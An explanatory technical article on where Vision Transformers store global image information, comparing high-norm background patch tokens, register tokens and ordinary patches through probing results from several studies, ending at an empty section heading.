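# Where Vision Transformers keep global image information: register tokens or many background patches

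## How a Vision Transformer represents an image

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, represents each patch as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which feeds image patches instead of words into a transformer, the architecture behind language models. ViTs now serve as general-purpose image encoders, and other systems use their vectors to classify pictures, outline objects or estimate depth.

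In many trained Vision Transformers, some patch vectors carry global information, meaning information about the whole image. For example, the vector for a patch of lawn may encode that there is a dog in the image. This sometimes comes at the expense of local information, meaning the patch's own content and position. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found global information concentrated in a few background patches with very long vectors, called high-norm tokens. It also reported that extra learned tokens in the input, called register tokens, take over their role. Researchers still disagree about how much this account explains.

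### From pixels to tokens

A Vision Transformer with patches of side P divides an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² patches. For example, a color image 224 pixels on a side with 14-pixel patches gives a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches, each holding 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 color values. A learned linear map turns each patch's values into a vector of fixed length D, such as 1,024, called the patch token. The model updates this token at every layer, and its value at a given layer is called its hidden state.

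The 588 color values don't record where the patch was in the image, so the model adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector for each place in the grid. Position is therefore available in every patch token before the first layer. If nobody can read it from a token at the last layer, the model's layers have either erased it or made it too hard to extract.

The model adds one more token, called [CLS], to the sequence, which brings the example image to 257 tokens. This token starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image, and its final value represents the whole image. The name stands for "class". *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) keeps the name even though its training uses no class labels, and describes the token's role as aggregating information from the entire sequence. Some models average the final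 patch tokens instead, which *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) describes as the other standard option.

Every layer then does the same two things to the hidden states h:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'))$$

The MLP is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. The plus signs are residual additions, where a layer computes a change to the hidden state and adds it. LN is layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate.

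Layer normalization brings a vector of length 500 and a vector of length 50 to roughly the same length before they enter attention, so attention never works with the raw length. The hidden state stays unnormalized and can keep growing as each layer adds to it, so a token can look very different before and after normalization. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, plotted both versions of one token in a large model and saw a handful of extreme coordinates dominate the hidden state, then shrink under layer normalization. Researchers may well disagree about the same token if one measures the hidden state and another measures what enters attention.

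### How information moves between tokens

Since the MLP and the normalization treat each token alone, self-attention is the only route by which information from one patch reaches another. Three learned linear maps turn each normalized token i into a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention weights and the output for token i are

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

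where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The match between the query of token i and the key of token j sets how much i receives from j, and the value of j is the content that i receives. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one for each receiving token. A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel (16 in a common size), joins their outputs and maps them back to length D.

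A token receives content from the tokens it attends to, so when a patch token attends to [CLS], content flows from [CLS] into the patch. The familiar heat maps of ViT attention usually show how much [CLS] attends to each patch at the last layer, where content flows from the patches into [CLS].

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, strip the update of a patch token down to its skeleton by leaving out the MLP, the normalization and the learned maps:

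$$h_i^{\text{next}} = h_i + a_{iC}\, h_C + \sum_j a_{ij}\, h_j$$

Here C stands for [CLS] and j runs over the patches. If patch i gives [CLS] a weight of 0.3, the update adds 0.3 times the [CLS] vector to the patch, and the weights on the patches sum to the remaining 0.7. A patch token can therefore acquire global information either by copying what [CLS] has already gathered (the [CLS] readout) or by gathering it directly from many other patches.

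Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head reaches. Some heads already attend to most of the image in the lowest layers, while others attend mainly to nearby patches, and the typical distance grows with depth. After a single layer, a patch token may therefore already contain information from the far corner of the image. Patch tokens are named for the patch they start from, so we can't infer from the name what a token holds twenty layers later.

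*Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) also notes that standard models apply exactly the same operations to the [CLS] token, which is supposed to be global, and the patch tokens, which are supposed to be local. In its measurements, self-attention makes [CLS] and patch tokens markedly more similar, and the layer normalization before attention brings their similarity back close to zero. Trained models therefore seem to separate the two kinds of token to some degree, but they have to learn to do so.

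### The models that recur

Nearly all the evidence comes from a few families of ViTs, which differ mainly in their training signal.

DINO, a method by Caron and colleagues, trains a network without labels. A "student" network receives small and large crops of an image and learns to match a "teacher" network's output for large crops of the same image. For example, the student learns to produce the same output for a crop showing a dog's paw as the teacher produces for a crop showing the whole dog. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights.

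Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) keep this [CLS] objective in *DINOv2* and add one for patches. They hide some patches from the student and train it to predict the teacher's outputs at those positions. They trained their largest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, on 142 million images and then trained the smaller released models to imitate it.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scales the recipe to 6.7 billion parameters and again distills smaller models from the result. Its training adds "Gram anchoring", a loss that keeps the similarities between an image's patch tokens close to those in an earlier version of the network. Unlike the worked example above, the model uses 16-pixel patches and introduces position in the attention operation, through rotary embeddings, instead of adding it to the tokens.

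*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs to identify which text in a batch belongs to which image. OpenCLIP is CLIP's open-source counterpart. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) reports OpenCLIP models trained on up to two billion pairs from the public LAION dataset.

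DeiT-III (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) trains a Vision Transformer by ordinary supervised learning on the class labels of ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs.

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen et al., 2021) introduces the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides 75% of an image's patches and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels.

Most of these objectives do not directly penalize a patch token for losing its local information. The losses of DINO, CLIP and DeiT-III apply to one output for the whole image, so a patch token affects the loss only through its contribution to that output. DINOv2 does set targets for individual patches, but the targets are the teacher's own patch vectors, which may themselves have lost local information. Only MAE ties its loss to the pixels at each position.

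In a model's name, the letter stands for the model's size and the number after the slash is the patch side in pixels, so ViT-L/14 is a large model with 14-pixel patches. The figures below for B, L and H come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, those for S from Caron and colleagues, and those for g from Oquab and colleagues.

| Size | Layers | Vector length D | Heads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
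| S (small) | 12 | 384 | 6 | 21 million |
| B (base) | 12 | 768 | 12 | 86 million |
| L (large) | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 307 million |
| H (huge) | 32 | 1,280 | 16 | 632 million |
| g (giant) | 40 | 1,536 | 24 | 1.1 billion |

### Reading a token and tampering with it

Researchers usually use a linear probe to find out what a hidden state contains. They run many images through the model, collect the hidden states and train a linear classifier or regressor to predict some property from them. The model's weights stay fixed, so any property the probe can predict on new images was already encoded in the hidden states, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

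To find where a model holds information, a probe has to see one token at a time. Darcet and colleagues test for global information by picking one token at random from each image and training a classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. To test for local information, they train one linear model to predict the token's place in the grid and another to reconstruct the patch's pixels. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the same three tasks. Many published "linear probing" scores, however, rate the model as a whole and don't show where in it the information is. For the DINOv2 scores, for example, Oquab and colleagues search over 13 learning rates, over one or four output layers, and over using [CLS] with or without the average of all patch tokens, then report the best result.

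A probe's accuracy can understate the information in a model or overstate how much of it the model uses. Kaiming He and colleagues got 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet from a linear probe on a size-L MAE model, and 84.9% when they fine-tuned the whole network. When they trained the model with a one-block decoder instead of the default eight blocks, the probe's accuracy fell to 65.5%, but the fine-tuned accuracy barely changed, at 84.8%. The useful information was probably there before fine-tuning in a form that a linear probe couldn't extract, though this isn't clean proof because fine-tuning changes the weights. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe has its own weights and labels and may pick up a pattern that no later layer uses.

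Learning what the model does with a token requires changing something during the computation and seeing how the output changes. The bluntest method is to set values to zero. Lappe and Giese do this to the last layer's attention weights, cutting [CLS] off from either the patch tokens or the register tokens, and compare the result with the normal output. Ma and colleagues make graded changes. They cap the attention from patches to [CLS] at 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 or 0 and spread the excess proportionally over the other tokens, so that the weights still sum to one. If an effect grows steadily as the cap is lowered, it is less likely to be an accident of breaking the network.

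Researchers can also set a token's whole hidden state to zero, but the results are hard to interpret. The token remains in the sequence. Layer normalization turns the zero vector into the layer's learned shift, so the token still has a key and a value and receives attention like any other token. The later layers also weren't trained on such inputs, so a drop in performance may come from the missing information or only from the unfamiliar input.

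Mean replacement is a gentler alternative. Write the hidden state of a token for image x as

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

where μ is the average over many images and δ(x) is whatever is particular to this one. Zeroing removes both parts. Mean replacement puts μ in place of h(x), so it removes only δ(x). Suppose that zeroing a token ruins the output and mean replacement leaves it intact. Then the later layers depended on a constant which that token supplies for every image, and the token's information about the particular image was dispensable. The method has its own weak spots. An average vector may resemble no real one, and the choice of average matters: a mean taken separately for each grid position still contains the position, while a mean over all patches does not.

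### What it means for information to live in a token

In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, one patch in the corner might show grass. The claim that this patch's token contains global information can mean at least three things.

The claim that a token holds global information, such as that the image shows a dog, can mean three things. The information may be decodable from the token, so that a probe on this token alone predicts "dog" well above chance. The model may also use the information from this token, so that later layers take it from there and removing it from the token changes the output. Or the information may be indispensable there, so that without this token the model no longer recognizes the dog, because no other token makes up for the loss.

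A model may not use all the information that can be decoded from its tokens. Even when it uses the information in a token, it may not need that particular token, because others can hold copies. For example, if fifty patch tokens each encode that the image contains a dog, replacing any one of them will barely change the output, but replacing all fifty may stop the model from recognizing the dog. An experiment that replaces tokens one at a time would therefore make each of them look unimportant.

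The disputes below often depend on which of these meanings an author intends, and authors easily shift from one to another. Darcet and colleagues propose that large models use certain tokens to "store, process and retrieve" global information. This is a claim about use, but their probes alone show only that the information is decodable. Whether a few tokens, many tokens, or both hold a ViT's global information is a separate question for each of the three meanings.

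## High-norm background patches and what probes read from them

The idea that a few patches hold a Vision Transformer's global information came from a practical failure. LOST is an algorithm that finds objects in photographs without any labels. With DINO's features, it correctly locates an object in 61.9% of images in VOC 2007, a standard collection of annotated photographs. When Darcet and colleagues ran it on DINOv2, the newer and generally stronger model, the figure was only 35.3%. They then plotted the attention from [CLS] to each patch in the last layer. DINO's maps follow the outlines of objects, but DINOv2's have isolated bright spots on empty background. DINO is the exception, since the spots also appear in DeiT-III, which learns from class labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from captions.

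### A small group of very long vectors

The bright spots in DINOv2 ViT-g belong to patch tokens whose output vectors are roughly ten times as long as those of other patches. Length here means the ordinary Euclidean norm of the hidden state,

$$\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_D^2}$$

taken before the model's final layer normalization, which would hide most of the difference. In DINO ViT-B/16 the norms of all patch tokens form a single group. In DINOv2 ViT-g they form two: most tokens have norms between 0 and 100, and a few lie far above. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 and found that 2.37% of patch tokens exceed it, or about 6 of the 256 in a 224-pixel image. They chose the cutoff by hand and note that other models may need a different one. Papers also call these tokens outliers, artifacts or rogue tokens.

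In ViT-g, a few tokens start to have larger norms than the rest around layer 15 of 40. Ma and colleagues saw norms rise sharply only around layer 17 of 24 in DINOv2 ViT-L, so the starting depth varies between models. High-norm tokens appear in ViT-g only after the first third of training. Darcet and colleagues compared six sizes of DINOv2, from tiny to giant, and found high-norm tokens only in the three largest, L, H and g.

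Most high-norm patches lie on parts of the picture with little detail. Darcet and colleagues measured this by comparing each patch with its four neighbors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They used the vectors right after the patch embedding, before attention had mixed information between patches, so the similarity reflects the picture rather than later processing by the network. Patches that end up with high norms resemble their neighbors much more than other patches do. They also tend to lie near the edges of the picture, where there is often background.

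Redundancy can't fully explain where high-norm tokens appear. A clear sky may fill a hundred patches that all look like their neighbors, yet only a handful of them have high norms. A patch's position in the grid can also matter. In the original DINOv2, high-norm tokens cluster in vertical stripes, and at some grid positions more than 20% of tokens have high norms. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to a training step that shrank the 16 by 16 grid of position embeddings to 7 by 7 without smoothing, so some columns received larger updates than others. The stripes disappeared when the researchers added smoothing.

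### Less information about the patch

Probes recover less local information from high-norm tokens than from ordinary patch tokens. In DINOv2 ViT-g, a linear probe identifies a patch's grid cell correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from a high-norm one. Its average error grows from 0.79 to 5.09 cells. When the patch's pixels are reconstructed, the error rises from 18.38 for ordinary tokens to 25.23 for high-norm ones, an increase of 37%. That increase may understate the loss, because flat patches of sky or wall should be easier to reconstruct than detailed ones.

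The 22.8% accuracy is far above the 0.4% expected from random guessing on a 16 by 16 grid, so the high-norm tokens still hold a good deal of position information.

Some of the gap may also come from the probe. Darcet and colleagues describe one probe per task, not separate probes for the two kinds of token. If that probe was trained on tokens in their natural proportions, only about one training example in forty was a high-norm token, so its weights were fitted almost entirely to the others. The probe might then do badly on high-norm tokens partly because they encode position in a different form. Training a probe on high-norm tokens alone would show how much of the gap comes from lost information.

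### More information about the image

To test for global information, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens from DINOv2 ViT-g. One classifier used a random high-norm token from each image, another used a random ordinary token, and a third used [CLS] for comparison. The results below are accuracies, in percent, on seven of their fourteen datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary token | High-norm token | [CLS] |
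|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Aircraft | aircraft types | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| CUB | bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Pets | cat and dog breeds | 47.8 | 94.1 | 96.9 |
| Flowers | flower species | 59.5 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| DTD | textures | 63.1 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Caltech-101 | everyday objects | 73.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 |

The Aircraft result is the most informative. To distinguish types of airliner, a classifier needs details such as the shape of the nose or the number of engines, and a patch of empty sky shows none of them. If a probe can read the type from that patch's token, attention must have carried the information there from elsewhere in the image. The comparison even favors ordinary tokens, because some of them lie on the aircraft.

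The random choice of token can't explain such differences. Darcet and colleagues repeated the random draw and found that accuracy on Aircraft had a standard deviation of 0.5 points for either kind of token. The largest standard deviation among Cars, Aircraft and CUB was 2.1 points, for high-norm tokens on CUB. A DINOv2 model they trained themselves gave similar results on Aircraft, with 73.3% accuracy for high-norm tokens and 15.5% for ordinary ones.

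Probes do better with high-norm tokens than with ordinary ones on all fourteen datasets. The lead is only 69.0% to 65.8% on ImageNet, because ordinary tokens also do well there. On Caltech-101 and VOC, high-norm tokens even slightly beat [CLS].

### The recycling hypothesis

Darcet and colleagues explain these findings with the hypothesis that a large model, if trained for long enough, learns to recognize redundant patches. It discards what their tokens held about the patch and reuses the tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. They consider this a problem only because it happens in patch tokens, at the expense of local information that tasks such as outlining objects may need. They therefore give the model registers to use instead, and models trained with registers no longer have high-norm patch tokens.

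The probes support the claim that high-norm patches store global image information, but they don't test whether attention passes it to other tokens. That can happen only if the high-norm token's value vector contains the information.

The limited evidence about those values is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. In OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues saw the background spots in maps made from keys and queries but not in maps made from values. They concluded that the value projection filters out whatever makes these tokens stand out. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* reports a similar pattern in the last layer of DINOv2 ViT-L, where certain tokens have keys with unusually large norms and values with unusually small norms. Other tokens may attend heavily to such a token and still receive little from it.

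This doesn't refute the retrieval hypothesis. A short vector can encode an aircraft type as well as a long one, and the value projection might remove only the component that makes the token long and leave the image content. The model could also retrieve the information in the middle layers. But supporting the hypothesis requires evidence about what later layers take from these tokens, which probes on the final output can't provide.

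### Which models have high-norm tokens

The hypothesis is about large models, and size does seem to matter in DINOv2, but it matters less in other families. Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III at both size B and size L, and wrote that they could not fully determine which aspects of training produce these tokens.

Two reproductions looked at smaller models. Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, examined DeiT-III at size S. They found high-norm tokens there, and found that registers partly reduce them. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, by Baxevanakis and three colleagues in Amsterdam, covers a much wider range of models. It reports high-norm tokens in DeiT-III at size S and in OpenCLIP at size B. In OpenCLIP, the size-B model even has considerably higher norms than the size-H model, which is several times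 larger. (The two reproductions share an author, Konrad Szewczyk, so they aren't fully independent.)

Long training could explain why such small models are affected. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026), a study of ViTs run at lower numerical precision, found many hot spots in irrelevant areas of DeiT-III at size S. It suggests DeiT-III's long training as a plausible cause, since the model is too small for its size to explain them. That fits the late appearance of high-norm tokens in DINOv2, but nobody in these studies tested the explanation by training the same small model for different lengths of time.

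Whether DeiT-III at size S has a separate group of high-norm tokens depends on the cutoff. Baxevanakis and colleagues plotted its token norms over 5,000 ImageNet images and found one broad, skewed group. Most tokens have norms between 200 and 900, and a long tail runs from 900 to 1,400. A token in the tail may have only two or three times the norm of a typical one, and maps of the norms look noisy instead of showing a few sharp spots. By contrast, OpenCLIP at size B and DINOv2 ViT-g each have two distinct groups.

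| Model family | What the output norms or maps show |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 | high-norm tokens at sizes L, H and g; none at tiny, S or B |
| DINO | none at S or B |
| OpenCLIP | high-norm tokens at every size examined, from B upward |
| DeiT-III | high-norm tokens at B, L and H; a long tail at S |
| MAE | no visible spots at L |
| PVT | two groups of norms at every size except the smallest, b0 |
| Swin | high norms in clusters that follow the content of the image |

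Neither DINO nor DINOv2 has high-norm tokens at size B. Darcet and colleagues contrasted a size-B DINO model with a giant DINOv2 model, which does have them, so DINO is less of an exception than their comparison suggests. The training method still makes a difference, because OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have high-norm tokens at size B. It is slightly puzzling that the released DINOv2 models at sizes S and B have none, since they learned to imitate the giant model.

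The masked autoencoder (MAE) is better evidence that the training objective matters, because it lacks the spots even at size L. Darcet and colleagues show this with pictures of the main directions of variation in its output, not a count of norms. They suggest that the spots are absent because MAE's loss applies only to individual patches and doesn't require a summary of the whole image. This is plausible, but MAE differs from the other models in other ways, such as receiving only a quarter of each image during training.

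### Why a top-2% cutoff always finds outliers

A cutoff of 150 would classify practically every token in DeiT-III-S as high-norm, so Baxevanakis and colleagues ranked each model's tokens by norm and treated the top 2% as outliers. *SinkPruner* (2026), a method for discarding image tokens in multimodal language models, also ranks tokens within each encoder, because norms in CLIP and DINOv2 differ greatly in scale and a fixed threshold would have to be recalculated for every new encoder.

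However, ranking labels the top 2% of tokens as outliers in every model, even if none of them are unusual. DINOv2 at size S has no high-norm tokens, but the rule still labels about 27 tokens per image as outliers on the 37 by 37 grid that the reproduction appears to have used. Ranking is useful for selecting tokens only after checking the distribution of norms for a second group, which would show that the model has high-norm tokens at all.

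The rule does provide a useful control, because DINOv2-S has no high-norm tokens. Any difference there between the top 2% and the rest must come from a milder effect, such as a general tendency of longer vectors to hold less local information, or from a probe that fits unusual tokens poorly.

### The probes repeated in six models

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* repeats the three probing tasks on DINOv2 at sizes g and S, DeiT-III at size M (medium), OpenCLIP at size B, and two transformers with a different design, Swin-S and PVT-b2. In each model, the outliers are the tokens selected by the top-2% rule. The position task trains a single probe on the tokens and scores it separately on each kind of token. The fourth column gives the average error of a probe that always guesses the center of the grid.

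| Model | Correct cell, ordinary (%) | Correct cell, top 2% (%) | Average miss, always guessing the center | Average miss, ordinary | Average miss, top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.48 | 7.60 | 14.15 | 0.67 | 7.41 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.05 | 19.18 | 14.15 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| DeiT-III-M | 7.53 | 7.05 | 5.35 | 4.29 | 3.88 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.76 | 8.19 | 5.35 | 3.87 | 6.38 |
| Swin-S | 19.44 | 13.38 | 3.04 | 2.67 | 2.59 |
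| PVT-b2 | 37.84 | 100.00 | 2.65 | 1.21 | 0 |

In DINOv2-g the loss of position information is even larger than Darcet and colleagues measured. Outside DINOv2, the position results for plain ViTs are hard to interpret. In DeiT-III-M, high-norm and ordinary tokens score almost the same. In OpenCLIP-B, a probe predicts the exact cell slightly more often from the top 2% of tokens by norm than from ordinary tokens, but its average error is much larger. The paper counts OpenCLIP-B as support for the original finding, but it also says that accuracy should take priority over distance, and by that standard the result is evidence against the finding. Ordinary tokens in these two models carry very little position information, so high-norm tokens have little of it to lose.

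OpenCLIP-B's average miss of 6.38 cells is also worse than the 5.35 cells from always guessing the center, which a probe could do if it had learned that it could read nothing from these tokens. The center baseline assumes that the tokens are spread evenly over the grid, and it would be higher if they were concentrated near the edge. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that a probe fitted mostly to ordinary tokens misreads the unusual ones.

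Pixel reconstruction and the classification probes give more consistent results. The classification probes measure ImageNet accuracy from one token after training on 200,000 images that contain at least one outlier. Swin and PVT have no [CLS] token, so the average of their final tokens replaces it.

| Model | Reconstruction error, ordinary | Reconstruction error, top 2% | ImageNet, ordinary (%) | ImageNet, top 2% (%) | ImageNet, [CLS] or average (%) |
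|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 337 | 926 | 50.04 | 68.33 | 81.56 |
| DINOv2-S | 383 | 522 | 55.61 | 57.00 | 74.81 |
| DeiT-III-M | 801 | 1,506 | 69.18 | 78.96 | 81.08 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 573 | 984 | 59.22 | 69.48 | 75.77 |
| Swin-S | 3,945 | 3,687 | 74.12 | 76.16 | 82.01 |
| PVT-b2 | 3,826 | 5,132 | 69.29 | 63.54 | 80.89 |

In all four plain ViTs, patch reconstruction error is higher for the top 2% of tokens by norm than for ordinary tokens: 2.7 times as high in DINOv2-g, 1.9 times in DeiT-III-M, 1.7 times in OpenCLIP-B and 1.4 times in DINOv2-S. DINOv2-S serves as a control because it has no high-norm tokens. Its increase accounts for some of the effect in the other models, but clearly not all of it.

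On ImageNet classification, the top 2% of tokens by norm lead the others by 18 points in DINOv2-g and by about 10 in DeiT-III-M and OpenCLIP-B. In DINOv2-S, the control and the one plain ViT without high-norm tokens, they lead by only 1.4 points, as the hypothesis predicts. So in three plain ViTs with quite different training, the highest-norm tokens hold more accessible information about the image's class than the others do.

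The size of that lead depends on the setup. For the same DINOv2-g model, Darcet and colleagues measured 69.0% for high-norm tokens, close to the reproduction's 68.33%, but 65.8% for ordinary tokens, compared with 50.04% in the reproduction. One reason may be that the reproduction used a smaller training set than ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million images.

It also used only ImageNet. Neither reproduction is known to have run DeiT-III or OpenCLIP on the Aircraft, Cars and CUB tests, which showed the largest differences in the original.

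The redundancy finding also holds in DINOv2-g, where Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm patches about 2.5 times as likely as ordinary ones to lie in areas with little information. DeiT-III-M and OpenCLIP-B show a similar pattern. In DINOv2-S the pattern reverses, and ordinary patches resemble their neighbors more than the top 2% by norm do.

#### Swin and PVT

The other two transformers don't follow the pattern. Swin restricts attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer. PVT, short for Pyramid Vision Transformer, starts with a fine grid of tokens and merges it into coarser ones. Swin's top 2% of tokens are slightly better than ordinary tokens at both reconstructing pixels and classifying images. Neither result suggests that these tokens lose local information in exchange for global information.

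PVT-b2 shows the opposite pattern. Its top 2% of tokens by norm are worse than ordinary tokens for classifying images, but a probe can predict their position perfectly. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the strong position information to PVT's convolutions, small filters that combine neighboring tokens and so preserve information about the layout. They also tested the trained position probe on smaller and smaller groups, from the top 50% of tokens by norm to the top 2%, and found that accuracy rose as the groups shrank.

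A simpler cause, PVT's small final grid, may contribute to the perfect score. The grid has only 49 cells, so the top 2% is about one token per image. If the longest vector nearly always appeared in the same few cells, the probe would need to learn little beyond those cells. The reproduction reports that PVT's high norms concentrate in particular regions. Either way, a long vector in PVT means something different from a long vector in DINOv2, and the recycling hypothesis has no support outside plain ViTs.

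### Bright spots without long vectors

Darcet and colleagues use "artifact" both for a bright spot in the attention map and for a token with a high norm. This causes no problems in DINOv2 ViT-g, where the attention and norm maps look nearly identical, but the maps differ in DINOv2 ViT-L. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* shows patches that dominate the attention map but have unremarkable output norms, and proposes calling them high-attention tokens. Similar tokens in language models, which attract excessive attention, are called "attention sinks", a name that *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) credits to Xiao and colleagues.

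The mismatch in ViT-L may come mostly from measuring at different points. The last layer computes its attention from the hidden states that enter it, while a map of output norms shows the hidden states that leave it. If the last layer reduces the norm of a token's vector, that token can receive high attention and still have an ordinary output norm.

Measurements by Ma and colleagues support this explanation. In 100 photographs, they selected background patches that receive more attention from [CLS] in the last layer than any patch on an object does, without using norms to select them. After the next-to-last layer, these patches had an average norm of 523, against 57 for patches on objects and 54 for the remaining background. They measured at that point because norms fall sharply in the last layer of DINOv2 ViT-L. So the high-attention tokens in this model are, on average, high-norm tokens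 too, though not always at the output, and a study that looks only there can miss them.

That explanation doesn't work for DINO, which has no high-norm tokens. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* finds the patch token most similar to [CLS] by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, and checks whether that patch lies inside the annotated box around the object. For a DINO ViT, it does in only 45.3% of images, about as rarely as for a supervised ViT (42.7%) or OpenCLIP (39.8%), both of which have high-norm tokens. For a convolutional network trained with the DINO method, the figure is 71.1%.

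## Global information in ordinary patches

DINO's background patches can resemble [CLS] without having high norms, so patch tokens may not need high norms to hold global information. Ordinary patch tokens also make up nearly 98% of patch tokens in DINOv2 ViT-g, so even a little global information in each could add up to a lot.

### What a probe reads from one ordinary token

In the single-token probes by Darcet and colleagues, ordinary tokens are nearly as accurate as high-norm ones on ImageNet (65.8% against 69.0%) but far less accurate on Cars (10.8% against 85.2%). The accuracies for five more of their datasets follow, in percent.

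| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary token | High-norm token | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 broad object types | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 object types | 81.3 | 93.7 | 94.5 |
| Places205 | types of scene | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| Food-101 | dishes | 74.2 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| SUN | types of scene | 37.7 | 78.5 | 78.6 |

Information about broad classes may look spread out because nearly every part of the picture contains evidence for them. CIFAR-10 requires telling a ship from a horse, for example, and a stretch of water is often enough for that. Telling two sedans apart may require seeing the shape of a headlight, which only a few patches show. The object also fills most of a typical CIFAR picture, so a random token usually lies on it. On CIFAR-10, the probe makes four times as many errors with ordinary tokens as with high-norm ones, so the scores are less close than they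 look.

The breadth of the classes can't be the whole explanation, though. Places205 and SUN are both labeled by type of scene, yet the gap between the two kinds of token is 2.0 points on Places205 and 40.8 on SUN. The amount of training data may matter too. ImageNet and Places205 are by far the largest of the fourteen datasets. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, while Cars has about 40. A probe trained on 1,300 examples per class can pick up a weak signal that a probe trained on 40 would miss, so the Cars score may partly reflect how hard the information is to find rather than how little of it there is.

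High-norm tokens also do unusually badly on the two large datasets, scoring 17.0 points below [CLS] on ImageNet and 11.3 below on Places205. On the other twelve datasets, they are never more than 8.2 points below. So the narrow gap between high-norm and ordinary tokens on ImageNet comes partly from the high-norm tokens' low score, and it doesn't show that ordinary tokens are nearly as good in general.

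*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports a much wider ImageNet gap in DINOv2 ViT-L, with accuracies of 73.3% for the central patch, 84.5% for a high-norm token and 85.6% for [CLS]. The central patch probably does better than a random one would, because photographers tend to center the object. On CIFAR-10 the gap is again small, at 98.0% against 99.2%.

None of these studies explains why a high-norm token gives 84.5% in ViT-L and only 69.0% in ViT-g. The models' [CLS] tokens score almost the same, so overall model quality isn't the reason. The two results may come from different ways of choosing the high-norm token or training the probe. Norms also fall sharply in the last layer of ViT-L, which may make its high-norm tokens easier for the probe to use, since a linear classifier can be hard to train on vectors with a few enormous coordinates. Someone would have to run both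 models through the same probe to find out.

### Why single tokens understate the total

A probe that uses one token at a time can miss information that is easy to read from many tokens together. Suppose a probe reads one number from each token, and this number averages +0.2 when the image contains a dog and −0.2 when it doesn't, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Guessing "dog" whenever a single token's number is positive is right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

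Now average the numbers from n tokens. If the noise is independent, its standard deviation shrinks to 1/√n, while the 0.2 stays the same. The accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\left(0.2\sqrt{n}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 256 patch tokens of a 224-pixel image this is Φ(3.2), or 99.9%. Every token looks almost useless by itself, and yet the image as a whole leaves almost no doubt.

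Real patches aren't independent. Neighbors show similar things, and attention feeds many tokens from the same sources. If the noise in any two tokens has correlation ρ, the accuracy of the average is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}}\right)$$

| Correlation ρ | Accuracy from 256 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 61% |

If the correlation between the tokens' errors is 0.1, averaging all 256 tokens reduces the error only about as much as averaging ten independent ones. With a correlation of 1, all the tokens have the same errors, so averaging doesn't reduce them.

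That last case helps distinguish two meanings of "spread out". Each patch token might hold its own piece of evidence about the image, or each might hold a copy of the same summary. Averaging the tokens helps a lot if they hold separate pieces of evidence, but very little if they hold copies.

There is some evidence of such a gain in models without [CLS]. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the average of all tokens beats one ordinary token on ImageNet by about 8 points in Swin-S and almost 12 in PVT-b2. These models normally classify from the average, so their training favors evidence that adds up across tokens. A model trained to use [CLS] might gain less.

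### Class information in supervised models

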